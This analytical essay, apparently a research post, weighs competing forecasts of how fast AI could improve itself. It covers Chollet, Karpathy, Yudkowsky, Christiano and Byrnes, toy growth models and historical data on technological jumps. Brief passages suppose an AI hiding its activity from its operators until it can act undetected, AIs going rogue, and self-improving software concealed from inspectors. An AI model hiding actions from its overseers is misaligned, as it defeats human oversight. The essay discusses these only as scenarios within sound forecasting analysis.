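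The first version also has to learn well. If each copy took a month to learn what a person learns in a day, ten thousand copies would still gain 27 years of experience a month, provided their lessons were all different. Large numbers could therefore make up for slow learning, which counts against Patel's view that an early version would give its owner only a small lead. But a poor learner would probably pick up the most obvious lessons, which are much the same in every office, so the copies' lessons would overlap.

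Learning could also take too much computation to do on this scale. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and in 2025 he expected AI training runs to reach 10^27 before long. If AI used data and computation as efficiently as people do, one such run would be enough for about 3,300 human lifetimes of learning, which he thinks would produce vastly superhuman AI almost immediately. If learning took a thousand times as much computation, the same run would be enough for only about three lifetimes, and competitors would have time to copy the method while its owner made it more efficient. Patel accepts that a company would win outright if a complete solution to continual learning dropped "out of nowhere", but he doesn't expect that to happen.

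## Chollet and Karpathy: a missing ingredient without an explosion

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library and the ARC-AGI tests, has long argued that language models can't handle problems unlike anything in their training. In 2017 he also argued that no kind of AI would set off an intelligence explosion. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, made a related case in October 2025. Neither man denies that AI will help improve AI, but they think technology has long been improving itself and that AI will continue that pattern.

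### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

In his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argues against the idea that recursive self-improvement would take an AI from slightly above the human level to far beyond it. Yudkowsky responded passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He aimed to show only that Chollet's arguments don't rule out an explosion, not that one will happen.

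Chollet starts by denying that general intelligence exists. In his view, octopuses and people are each good at being the kind of animal they are. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems.

Yudkowsky answers that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, and we don't live in one. His example is Laplace's rule for predicting coin flips. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of another head at

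(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the next flip a 151/227 chance of heads, or about 67%. The rule starts with no information about the coin, but it can learn any coin's bias. A rule that always predicted 73% would do slightly better on one particular coin and badly on most others. People are more general still, because they can notice when heads and tails are alternating, which Laplace's rule can't detect.

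Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here, but Chollet doesn't need the theorem. His more important claim is that a mind's power depends on its surroundings. Children who grow up in the wild never learn to speak, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago had little to work with. Chollet thinks most human intelligence is in our tools, books and institutions. People with very high IQs don't take over the world, so he expects an AI with a superhuman brain and a human body to achieve about as much in the modern world as a clever person does.

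Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs experience but sees no reason it should need much. Human Go players learn from a huge collection of past games, yet AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after only three days of self-play. Few subjects are as easy to practise alone as Go, but Yudkowsky also asks why an AI couldn't just "eat the Internet".

He also has a good answer to the argument from IQ. He thinks the differences between people are too small to show what other minds could do. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten. That is too few for natural selection to favour the combination, so nearly everyone must share the same basic design. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than anyone else's, or 10,000 times faster.

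Chollet says that creating superhuman AI will take a whole civilisation, and that one such AI, like one person, will be unable to build its successor alone. Yudkowsky replies that single minds sometimes beat large groups, as when Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people, led by four chess masters, who coordinated their moves online. Yudkowsky also says it makes no practical difference whether the "one" AI is really a hundred working together. This second reply is stronger, because a company that can run one copy can probably run many.

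The argument from science is harder to dismiss. In an interview with Lex Fridman, *François Chollet: Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet said that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to tools such as computers, which lead to more discoveries, but that it uses exponentially growing resources to make linear progress. He cited work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries and found no upward trend over a century or more. Chollet thinks this is because researchers make the easy discoveries first, leaving their successors with more to learn, more colleagues to coordinate with and more expensive experiments to run. He compared this to a device whose engine pushes harder as it accelerates, but whose top speed is still limited by air resistance. He said the argument was an intuition rather than a proof.

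Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, but blamed human bureaucracy and the need to educate every new scientist from scratch. Chollet had also claimed that no complex real-world system keeps growing exponentially. Yudkowsky answered that the world economy does.

They may partly be disagreeing about units. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, points out that chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. But Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Experts' ratings of discoveries have no natural unit either, so a flat line on that scale doesn't establish that science's powers are growing linearly.

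The two also disagree about how much thinking speed matters. Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might be 50 times faster. If f is the share of research time that faster thinking can't shorten, the speed-up is

1 / (f + (1 − f)/1000).

A speed-up of 50 means that f is about 2%. If f were 20%, progress could be at most five times faster, however quickly the researchers thought. Neither man offered evidence about f.

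### What Chollet expects now

Chollet is now trying to build what he thinks is missing. In January 2025 he and Mike Knoop announced Ndea, a laboratory that combines deep learning with program synthesis, which looks for short programs that explain the data. They thought program synthesis was about where deep learning had been in 2012, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns like humans*. If it developed as fast as deep learning did, it would produce its equivalent of ChatGPT in about 2035.

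His date for AGI is earlier than that. Summify's *François Chollet*, an automated summary of his March 2026 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, gives 2030 as his prediction in one place and as an early possibility in another. It puts the chance of early success for Ndea's approach at 10 to 15%, so he presumably thinks somebody else is more likely to reach AGI first. The summary also misspells Ndea throughout, so its figures may be unreliable.

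Chollet still believes that something is missing. In a 2025 conference abstract, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he wrote that large-scale pretraining has "plateaued on true generalization". He told Fast Company Middle East, in *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, that the models know more than any person but are bad at recombining what they know to understand something new. He also said that even a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't show human-level ability, because each game takes five or ten minutes to learn, while people learn for decades. He said this when the test launched in March 2026, months before Astra scored 99.9%, so he wasn't reacting to that result.

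It is less clear whether Chollet still rejects an intelligence explosion. He doesn't seem to have publicly withdrawn or reaffirmed his 2017 argument since founding Ndea, but the company's publicity is hard to reconcile with it. The statement in Y Combinator's *Ndea* promises a "factory for rapid scientific advancement" and says that faster science "hinges on one factor", AI that can invent things independently. The headline of Kowatek's *Forget Nvidia* quotes a hope for AI that keeps improving itself with "no bottlenecks in sight", whereas in 2017 Chollet thought better minds would change little because of bottlenecks.

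The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. Chollet told Fridman that people can "absolutely accelerate" problem-solving, so he could expect science to speed up without an explosion. Summify reports his guess that AGI could be fewer than 10,000 lines of code working on a large store of knowledge, which fits his old view that most intelligence lies outside the brain. But a program that short could spread very quickly, and the knowledge it needs may already be online. Start-ups have reasons to sound optimistic, so Ndea's slogans are weak evidence of what he privately expects.

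### Karpathy: ten years of work, then ordinary growth

Karpathy told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that AI agents can't yet do the job of an employee or even an intern because they aren't intelligent enough, are poor at using computers, and don't remember what people tell them. He thinks researchers can solve these problems in about ten years. When Patel asked why it wouldn't take one year or fifty, Karpathy said he was going by his 15 or so years in the field and that it "just feels like a decade". Fortune (2025) reported that he also thinks companies exaggerate what their agents can do.

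Karpathy only partly expects a new paradigm. He says the whole field has changed direction two or three times during his career, and he expects it to happen again. But when Patel suggested that he wasn't expecting any giant paradigm shifts, he mostly agreed. He expects data, chips, software and algorithms each to get about 20% better, with no one improvement dominating. Five gains of 20% would multiply to about 2.5 times, but none of them would give its discoverer much of a lead.

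Karpathy's patience comes from his experience with self-driving cars. A truck drove itself in a demonstration in 1986, and in about 2014 he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo, but he says self-driving still isn't nearly finished. Each additional nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work, and Tesla managed two or three nines in his five years there. The extra nines matter because errors accumulate over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time, compared with 90% for a system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time.

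This is a good reason to expect delays wherever mistakes have serious consequences, which Karpathy thinks includes a lot of software. It applies less to laboratory research, where an AI that usually fails can still be valuable if its results are easy to check. The need for more nines of reliability could therefore keep AI out of hospitals without much slowing the development of better AI.

Karpathy expects the finished systems to have little effect on the rate of economic growth. He looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in the GDP figures and couldn't find it. The first iPhone didn't have an App Store, and its improvements spread so slowly that they blended into the usual growth of about 2% a year. He expects the same from AI. He thinks that the world has been in an intelligence explosion for decades, and that an AI that helps engineers build the next AI is in the same category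 as a compiler or a search engine.

Patel objected that human-level AI would itself be labour, like adding ten billion people who could find their own work and start their own companies. Karpathy replied that computers were labour too, since they took over jobs people used to do, and it was still "business as usual".

Patel also pointed out that growth had sped up before, from about 0.2% a year to 2% with the Industrial Revolution. That cut the economy's doubling time from about 350 years to 35. Another tenfold increase, to 20%, would cut it to just under four years, short enough to meet the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. Karpathy was suspicious of the early records and said Patel was assuming a sudden jump without historical precedent. Patel answered that nobody looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would have found one decisive invention, but growth still became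 ten times faster.

That is Patel's best point, because Karpathy argues mostly against AI arriving suddenly, and growth can speed up a great deal without that. Patel's other example, Hong Kong and Shenzhen, is less convincing. Both grew by more than 10% a year for decades, but they were catching up with richer places and could copy existing technology.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy's position isn't defensible, partly because Karpathy is denying the premise of AGI. This criticism has some merit. Karpathy defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, but when Patel asks how AGI would affect growth, he talks about systems that succeed at some tasks and fail at others. His forecast is plausible for those systems, but he says little about what happens when they stop failing. He did say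 he was "pretty willing to be convinced".

Karpathy doesn't find gradual change especially reassuring. He expects life with superintelligence to be "extremely foreign", and thinks people will most likely lose understanding and control gradually. He imagines many competing AIs, some of which go rogue while others fight them off, which is much the same situation that LeCun describes as a reason not to worry.

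He also says language models have no culture of their own. They don't write books for each other or build up knowledge for their own use, and he expects that to change. If it does, Chollet's argument from culture is much weaker, because AIs could add to their culture as fast as they can read and write.

Karpathy doesn't appear to have revised his growth forecast since the interview. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites his 2026 work on using AI to run experiments that improve AI, and counts it as a minor example of AI automating part of its own development. He would presumably call that business as usual too.

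### Returns on reinvested intelligence

A simpler relative of Bostrom's equation helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that an AI's intelligence, I, improves at the rate

dI/dt = c × I^p.

The number c sets the initial pace, and p describes the return on reinvested intelligence. If I doubles, the rate of improvement is multiplied by 2^p. At p = 0 a more intelligent AI improves no faster than before, at p = 1 it improves twice as fast, and at p = 2 four times as fast. Starting from I = 1, the solution is e^(ct) when p = 1, and otherwise

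I(t) = [1 + (1 − p)ct]^(1/(1 − p)).

With c = 0.5 a year, it gives these values:

| p | After 1.8 years | After 4 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 4 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 33 |
| 1.25 | 2.8 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 10 | Infinite at 2 years | – |

Chollet's linear progress corresponds to p = 0. Karpathy's steady growth corresponds to p = 1 with c at about 0.02, so each doubling takes 35 years. An intelligence explosion in the strict sense needs p above 1, but growth can also be fast at p = 1. If c were 5, intelligence would grow about 150-fold in the first year.

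After 1.8 years, every row except the last is between 1.9 and 2.8. With real measurements, it would be hard to tell the steady line from the row that reaches infinity in year eight. Someone who saw two years of modest progress with a new method would therefore learn little about whether an explosion was coming.

Economists have a related model, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies to AI. Let A be the efficiency of the AI software and L the number of researchers improving it:

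dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − b)

Here δ is each researcher's productivity. Because researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is at most 1. The number b is positive because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − b, so growth is slower than exponential. If AIs do the research on a fixed stock of chips, however, more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers, and L rises in proportion to A. Then

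p = 1 + λ − b.

For example, if λ = 0.75 and b = 0.5, p is 0.5 with human researchers and 1.25 with AI researchers. Ideas are equally hard to find in both cases, but only the AI case explodes. This is a serious problem for Chollet's comparison with science, because a discovery in physics doesn't immediately produce more physicists. His evidence still matters, since p stays below 1 if b is larger than λ. In this version p also stays below 2, because reaching 2 would require no duplication and no increase in difficulty.

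Chollet's claim is more pessimistic than the economists' model because he says further progress becomes exponentially harder. If he is right, and AI's research ability grows only in proportion to its progress, each step will take longer than the last. But if research ability also grows exponentially with each step, as playing strength does with chess ratings, it could keep up with the rising difficulty or even outpace it, so the dispute about units affects the forecast.

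Nobody can measure p for an undiscovered method. Researchers would need to observe how the method's rate of improvement changed as it became more capable, ideally while AI was doing the research. Language models can provide some such data, but b might be very different for a method whose easy improvements are all still available. Researchers would also have to agree on a scale for I. The economists' model avoids that problem by using efficiency, which is why *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a labour explosion. The model doesn't cover AI that becomes more intelligent as well as cheaper to run, so the true p could be higher.

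### Laboratories, factories and laws

The infinite value in the table isn't a literal prediction. Some limit outside the formula must eventually slow growth, though that could happen far above the human level.

One such limit is generation time, the time it takes to make an improvement and use it to make the next. The formula assumes that every gain helps immediately. Suppose instead that p = 2 and c = 0.5, but each round of improvement takes six months and the AI can't use its gains until the round ends. After two years, when the formula puts I at infinity, I is only about 3.7. After three years it is 19, and after four it is about 3,200. A fixed delay prevents I from reaching infinity, but in this example it only postpones explosive growth by roughly two years.

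A round of self-improvement might take hours if an AI only rewrites the software around itself, months if it trains a new model, and years if it needs new chips. If the gains come mainly from software, factories matter little until software improvements run out. If each gain needs better chips, Chollet and Karpathy are probably right about the pace, at least until AI can also speed up factory construction.

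Laboratory experiments and drug trials cause similar delays. AI research depends less on the physical world because most of its experiments run on computers. Yudkowsky thinks faster researchers would choose smaller experiments. He argues more generally that intelligent agents find ways around bottlenecks, and imagines an AI that could design proteins to build whatever it needed. That might work, but somebody would first have to make and test the proteins in a laboratory.

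Governments could also slow the loop deliberately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions limits on how much AI may improve each month and compulsory pauses at certain levels of capability. A binding monthly limit would force p close to 0, whatever the technology allowed. But inspectors would need to detect the improvement. They can easily find a chip factory, but a program that rewrites itself on a few computers its owner already has would be much easier to hide.

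## Whether unfinished versions of a new method are useful

Patel expects companies to sell continual learning while it still works badly, whereas Byrnes expects the next method to do nothing remarkable until researchers have nearly finished it. Each forecast depends on the premise that language models lack something, and also on a claim about how useful partial versions of a method are, meaning early, inefficient or incomplete forms. If partial versions are useful, people will buy them, study them and have some time to react. If they are nearly useless, the first version that impresses anyone may be almost finished.

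### A slightly worse AI, slightly earlier

Christiano made the general case that partial versions would be useful in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. In the version of the argument that he and Yudkowsky debated in 2021, somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, and the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, affecting growth and military power almost as much. The economy therefore shouldn't go from growing 3% a year to 3,000% without spending some time at around 30%.

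The first step is hard to deny. Christiano supports the second with an argument about investors. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum should have bought an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and its owner would have collected six months of extraordinary profits. Somebody would probably have done so. Investors could have reasoned the same way six months before that, and so on, so the argument implies a whole series of earlier, weaker systems.

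He applies the same idea to self-improvement. If a prototype could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, some system years earlier could have done it in a month and would have become superintelligent first.

This kind of takeoff is gradual but still quick. Christiano imagines AI doubling the speed of AI research, doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again after three. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds

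12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months.

Twenty-four months is also the upper limit of Byrnes's forecast. Christiano expects AI to be earning trillions of dollars and doing a good part of the research by the time those 24 months begin, while Byrnes expects that hardly anyone will have heard of the method by then.

Useful partial versions don't guarantee a slow takeoff by Christiano's economic test, either. A commenter on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* estimated how fast AI output could grow and still meet the test, assuming it simply adds to human output. If human output is 100 and AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that rise began, AI output was only about 1.2, so the total was about 101, or a little less once ordinary growth is included. The economy has therefore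 just doubled over four years before it first doubles in one, as the test requires. If AI output grows much faster than threefold a year, the economy doesn't complete that four-year doubling first, however useful the early versions were.

Christiano himself wasn't certain. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Nineteen insights out of twenty

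Yudkowsky agrees that a slightly worse version will exist, but he doubts that it will matter. He argues that an AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights needn't have 95% of the ability, let alone 95% of the effect. A nuclear pile that very nearly sustained a chain reaction existed about an hour before the first one that did. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower than their first successful one. He makes the same point about Bitcoin by asking which cryptocurrency had all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions a year earlier.

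One of Yudkowsky's examples is weaker than he suggests. He points out that the first version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, wasn't good enough to start replacing other methods, while AlphaFold 2 was. But he also says that the first version had already shocked the field. A partial version can therefore be nearly useless and still serve as a warning of what is coming, provided somebody publishes the results.

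Yudkowsky's other reason is that the world outside the laboratory has thresholds. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators will avoid doing anything suspicious, but it may act once it can hide everything. Regulation creates thresholds too. In 2021 scientists could design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay came afterwards, so an AI that did the design in an hour would have saved very little time. He also imagines a company whose technology could produce a true self-driving car, but the world ends a few years before regulators would have approved it.

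Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and data centres all leave room for improvement, and that it was unlikely that every country would refuse. His argument is the stronger one. Even Yudkowsky named programming assistants as a product that regulators would mostly leave alone, and they have since become a large business. But this doesn't show that a new method's early versions would be good enough to sell.

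Christiano also responds to the examples of sudden success. He accepts that individual projects often make huge gains from one trick, but he doesn't expect this at the leading edge of a large field, where people have already made the easy improvements. In another of his 2021 conversations with Yudkowsky, he said that the longer people have searched an area, the more confident he is that a big improvement will take a lot of work. He thinks this pattern is very strong in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors. He attributes the abrupt improvement in Go programs to the work passing from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and he thinks even this jump was equivalent to only a few years of progress.

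That reply fits language models well but a new paradigm badly. This dispute is about a method that industry has mostly ignored, so the easy improvements probably haven't been made yet. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on the relevant research had reached only $100 billion and then somebody spent $1 trillion in a single year. Spending on a neglected method could easily grow by a larger proportion if the method began to work, because the money now going into language models could move to it. Christiano doubted that the technology behind AGI would be so separate. He thinks AI methods are much the same, so whatever helps with general problem-solving should also help with the things people already do with machine learning. People who say AI needs a new paradigm at least partly disagree.

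### The argument applied to a new paradigm

Greenblatt thinks most of *Takeoff Speeds* still applies if language models are a dead end. In his reply to Byrnes, he expected researchers to have a weaker version of any new method first, and perhaps to use it together with language models. The method would then change existing trends, possibly quite sharply, instead of starting a separate one from scratch.

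He also suggested training an early brain-like system partly by imitation. People imitate much less than language models do, but he thinks a modified version of the brain's algorithm would probably do better if it also spent 10^26 operations learning to imitate the best data. Developers could then get something useful from the method while the rest of it was still weak.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a module installed in a clever woman's brain makes her repeat whatever she has heard somebody say in the same situation. He expects the module to hinder her learning. He also expects any AI that relies on imitation to be no better than a language model. Such a system wouldn't count against his forecast, because the forecast covers only the period between AI first doing something impressive that language models can't do and the arrival of superintelligence.

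Another reader of Byrnes's essay argued that an incomplete copy of the brain's algorithm should be useful, unless one change provided most of the benefit. Natural selection works by local search, so the algorithm must consist of many changes that were each useful when they appeared. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but if you copy a modern engine piece by piece, you may have nothing that runs until you add the last piece.

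Both descriptions could be right about the same brain, because the order in which people build the parts matters. Researchers who copy the brain's circuits from neuroscience papers are like the person copying the engine. LeCun's company is more like the original engineers, because it wants to build simple systems that already work and then improve them. If both groups were working towards the same algorithm, LeCun's company might produce many useful versions along the way, while the researchers copying the brain might produce none until they finished.

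The reader who brought up the steam engine also suggested that rat brains may already contain all the fundamental insights behind intelligence. On this view, evolution needed a lot more genetic code to supply a larger brain with oxygen and prevent brain cancer, but a researcher could scale up an AI by changing one number and buying more chips. If so, AI as intelligent as a rat would be a working partial version of the new method and a very important discovery, although a customer who can already ask a language model to write software might see little use for it.

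In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says an early version of the next method might be earning money in robotics shortly before superintelligence arrives. He doesn't expect that to alert anyone, because robots that move well wouldn't look like a step towards AI that can run a company. His forecast therefore allows for some useful partial versions, as long as their uses are narrow enough that few people recognise what the method could lead to.

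### Five missing parts

How useful an incomplete method is depends on how its parts combine. A toy model with invented numbers makes this easier to see. Suppose a system needs five parts. Each begins at a level of 0.1, and researchers raise them to 1 in turn. If x(1) to x(5) are the levels of the parts, three simple rules for overall ability are

average = [x(1) + x(2) + x(3) + x(4) + x(5)] / 5

product = x(1) × x(2) × x(3) × x(4) × x(5)

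weakest part = the smallest of x(1), …, x(5).

| Parts finished | Average | Product | Weakest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

The research is the same in every column. If ability is the average of the parts, each completed part adds the same amount, and the system has more than half its final ability with two parts still missing. If ability depends on the weakest part, completing the first four parts doesn't improve it. If ability is the product of the parts, it rises tenfold with each one, but 90% of the total increase comes from the last. That growth would look steady on a logarithmic scale, which matters if the people watching have a measure sensitive enough to tell 0.001 from 0.01, though a customer probably wouldn't notice the difference.

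Having more missing parts doesn't by itself make the takeoff gradual. With twenty parts instead of five, each one would add only 0.045 to the average. But under the other two rules, ability would still go from 0.1 to 1 when researchers finished the twentieth, though that would happen later. LeCun could therefore be right that AI lacks several separate abilities but wrong that progress will be gradual, and some of the parts he lists do depend on each other.

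Most of the suddenness comes from assuming that researchers finish each part in one step. If the last part instead improved evenly from 0.1 to 1 over five years, ability would also rise evenly over those years under the weakest-part and product rules. This is why it matters whether a partial version is incomplete or merely inefficient. Byrnes usually talks about systems that lack something essential, while Greenblatt mostly describes systems that have every essential part but run inefficiently. An inefficient system can do useful work for someone who can afford to run it, so both men could be right about the kind they have in mind. Their disagreement would then be about which kind researchers will have first.

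The model also shows how better language models could make a new method look more sudden. Suppose ability is the average and people pay attention to the new method only when it overtakes language models. If language models are at 0.2 on this scale, the new method overtakes them after one part, with four still to come. If they are at 0.7, it overtakes them after four parts, with only one still to come.

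Nobody knows which rule applies to human-level intelligence, and the truth is probably some mixture. Language models are evidence against the harshest rules. The sceptics say these models lack continual learning, a good world model or some more basic ability, yet the models do a great deal of valuable work, so at least some of the parts aren't indispensable. Byrnes would answer that language models made up for the missing parts by copying people who had all of them. That's a fair answer, but his forecast then depends on nobody finding a similar workaround for the next method.

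### A thousand years of progress at once

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, tried to find out how often technology really jumps. The researchers looked for inventions that people thought had caused sudden progress, chose ways to measure them and collected historical data. They examined 38 trends from 21 case studies, including bridge spans, explosives, book production and chess programs. For each new record, they asked how many years early it had arrived:

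years early = (improvement ÷ previous yearly rate) − years since the last record.

Suppose a technology had been improving by 2 units a year and then improved by 200 units in five years. At the old rate, that would have taken 100 years, so the new record came 95 years early. The researchers called a jump substantial if it was at least 10 years early, large if it was at least 100 years early, and robust if they judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

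The researchers found that 63 separate events had caused 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. But most of the trends were too rough for anyone to be sure. Only ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust, and only 12 of the 38 trends had any. The researchers had deliberately picked trends that looked likely to jump, so they treat that 32% as roughly an upper limit for technology in general. On average, a trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years. That would make the chance of one in any given decade about 1%, although thousands of the years in the data come from ancient history, when people documented little and rarely built anything record-breaking.

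These figures support Christiano's view that sudden progress is unusual. They are weaker evidence about what happens after someone finds a new paradigm, because most new records in a trend come from improving something that already exists. A forecaster needs to know how often a fundamentally new method causes a jump, and that rate should be higher than the average for all years.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, noticed that several of the ten events involved a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909. But aeroplanes couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By 1919, when two British airmen made the crossing, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as ships. Speed and range had both improved step by step, but the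 record jumped because earlier aeroplanes couldn't fly far enough to set one.

This is a real example of the toy model's weakest-part rule, and it partly supports both sides. The jump was real, but anyone who followed aviation had seen aeroplanes get faster and fly further for sixteen years, and those aeroplanes had other uses. Grace makes a similar point about the first intercontinental missile, which could have carried a weapon across the Atlantic far faster than any bomber. A missile has to travel extremely fast to get that far, so someone watching rockets improve could have predicted a jump in crossing speed once their range was long enough. People who measured the parts of a new AI method separately might get a similar warning, but only if they knew which parts mattered.

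Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for what Byrnes expects. Over about a thousand years, the energy explosives released per unit of weight rose from roughly 0.5 to 2 times that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times. Grace lists several features that might explain this jump, including a newly discovered physical process, a threshold in the amount of material, and the fact that scientists understood the possibility only after it was already worth a huge effort. An undiscovered learning algorithm could share all of these. But Grace also lists the Manhattan Project's cost, about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, whereas Byrnes expects a handful of people to finish the work cheaply. AI Impacts also found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons were more cost-effective than conventional explosives, so even in this case the early version was powerful but expensive.

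Whether something counts as a jump can depend on what people choose to measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a short message it was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend, but a letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also stopped working after about a month, yet this plainly partial version caused one of the largest jumps in the study.

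In some of the cases, the new technology mainly made later progress faster. Before ceramic superconductors, the highest temperature at which any known material would superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year. After them it rose by 5.7 degrees a year, about 14 times as fast. The first of these materials wasn't far above the old trend. A related material produced the big jump the following year, equal to about a century of progress at the old rate. A new AI method could also begin with a result that surprises experts but barely improves on the record.

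Neither of the AI trends in the study jumped even ten years ahead of its earlier rate of progress. AlexNet made far fewer mistakes than the previous year's winner of its image recognition contest, but errors had already been falling, so it wasn't ten years ahead of the trend, though that result rests on only two years of earlier competition data. The best chess programs never jumped that far between 1984 and 2018. But AlexNet changed the direction of the whole field without counting as a substantial jump, which is a problem for using the study to reassure people. If AI was already improving quickly, a takeoff from obscurity to superintelligence in two years wouldn't need to be a hundred years ahead of the trend.

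There may also be no earlier trend to compare the new method with. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats progress that starts from zero separately from jumps in an existing trend. Such jumps seem to be rare, but every measure that starts at zero must leave it once. If the new method does nothing of interest until it is nearly complete, its first impressive result is progress from zero, and the study's low counts of jumps in existing trends are not much evidence about it.

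### Where language models' efficiency came from

AI researchers often describe progress in language models as a long series of small improvements, which would support the gradualists' view. One widely used estimate is that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of this gain. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much efficiency each had contributed. Together these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from published research brought the total to less than a hundredfold, which left most of the estimated gain unexplained.

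They found much of it by training models at different sizes. The larger the model, the more computation was saved by switching from an LSTM, an older kind of network, to a transformer, the design behind today's language models. After accounting for this, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of which came from the switch to transformers.

A reader of *Takeoff Speeds* had proposed something similar as a route to a fast takeoff. Some algorithms improve on others by an amount that grows with the size of the problem. A simple method for sorting n items takes about n^2 steps, while a better one takes about n × log2(n). The better method is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster for a million. Someone who tried both only on short lists would badly underestimate the difference on long ones.

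The transformer is evidence that one new design can matter more than many refinements, which supports Yudkowsky and Byrnes against the idea that big insights are rare. But it didn't produce a sharp takeoff. Its early versions were already useful for translation, and its advantage over older designs grew over several years as companies built larger models. In small experiments it would have looked like one more decent improvement. Whether a new paradigm would advance as gradually depends partly on how much computing power is already available when somebody finds it.

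In his later post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), which he summarises in a note to *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes also argues that it is somewhat misleading to describe this progress as a long tail of improvements. Gundlach and colleagues' results fit this fairly well, because they found that one change accounted for most of the improvement. Their results don't support his further claim that brain-like AI wouldn't need a long run of improvements, because experiments on language models can't show how many improvements an undiscovered algorithm will need.

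### Reasoning models as a test

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a language model trained by trial and reward to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. The full version followed in December, and outsiders could measure the change from earlier models. Users had already been getting better answers for about two years by asking ordinary models to think step by step, which was a partial version of the same idea.

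Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its 2026 table, the scores were:

| Date | Score | Pace since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| June 2024 | 130.0 | 3.4 points a year |
| December 2024 | 142.7 | 25 points a year |

Epoch's later figures put the rise since then at about 14 points a year.

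Models gained 12.7 points in the second half of 2024. At the pace of 2023 and early 2024, that gain would have taken about 3.8 years, so by AI Impacts' formula the December result came about 3.3 years early. The group requires ten years for even a moderate jump. The 3.3-year estimate is also generous, because the earlier pace is based on only two data points and other improvements arrived during the same six months.

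The faster rise that followed was arguably more important. The index rises 14 points a year, about four times as fast as it did before mid-2024. Extending the old trend from June 2024 gives a score of about 138 for September 2026, while starting from o1 and adding 14 points a year gives about 167. As with superconductors, the new method gave a modest jump and then a much steeper trend, so people who looked only for a jump would have missed most of the improvement.

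Gradualists can fairly count reasoning models as a success for their view. The idea had a useful early form, OpenAI released a preview before the full version, and improvement afterwards was fast but steady. People have had nearly two years to use reasoning models and argue about them, and none has become superintelligent. If trial-and-reward training is as large a change as its admirers think, it is a recent example of a new method that was useful at many stages of its development.

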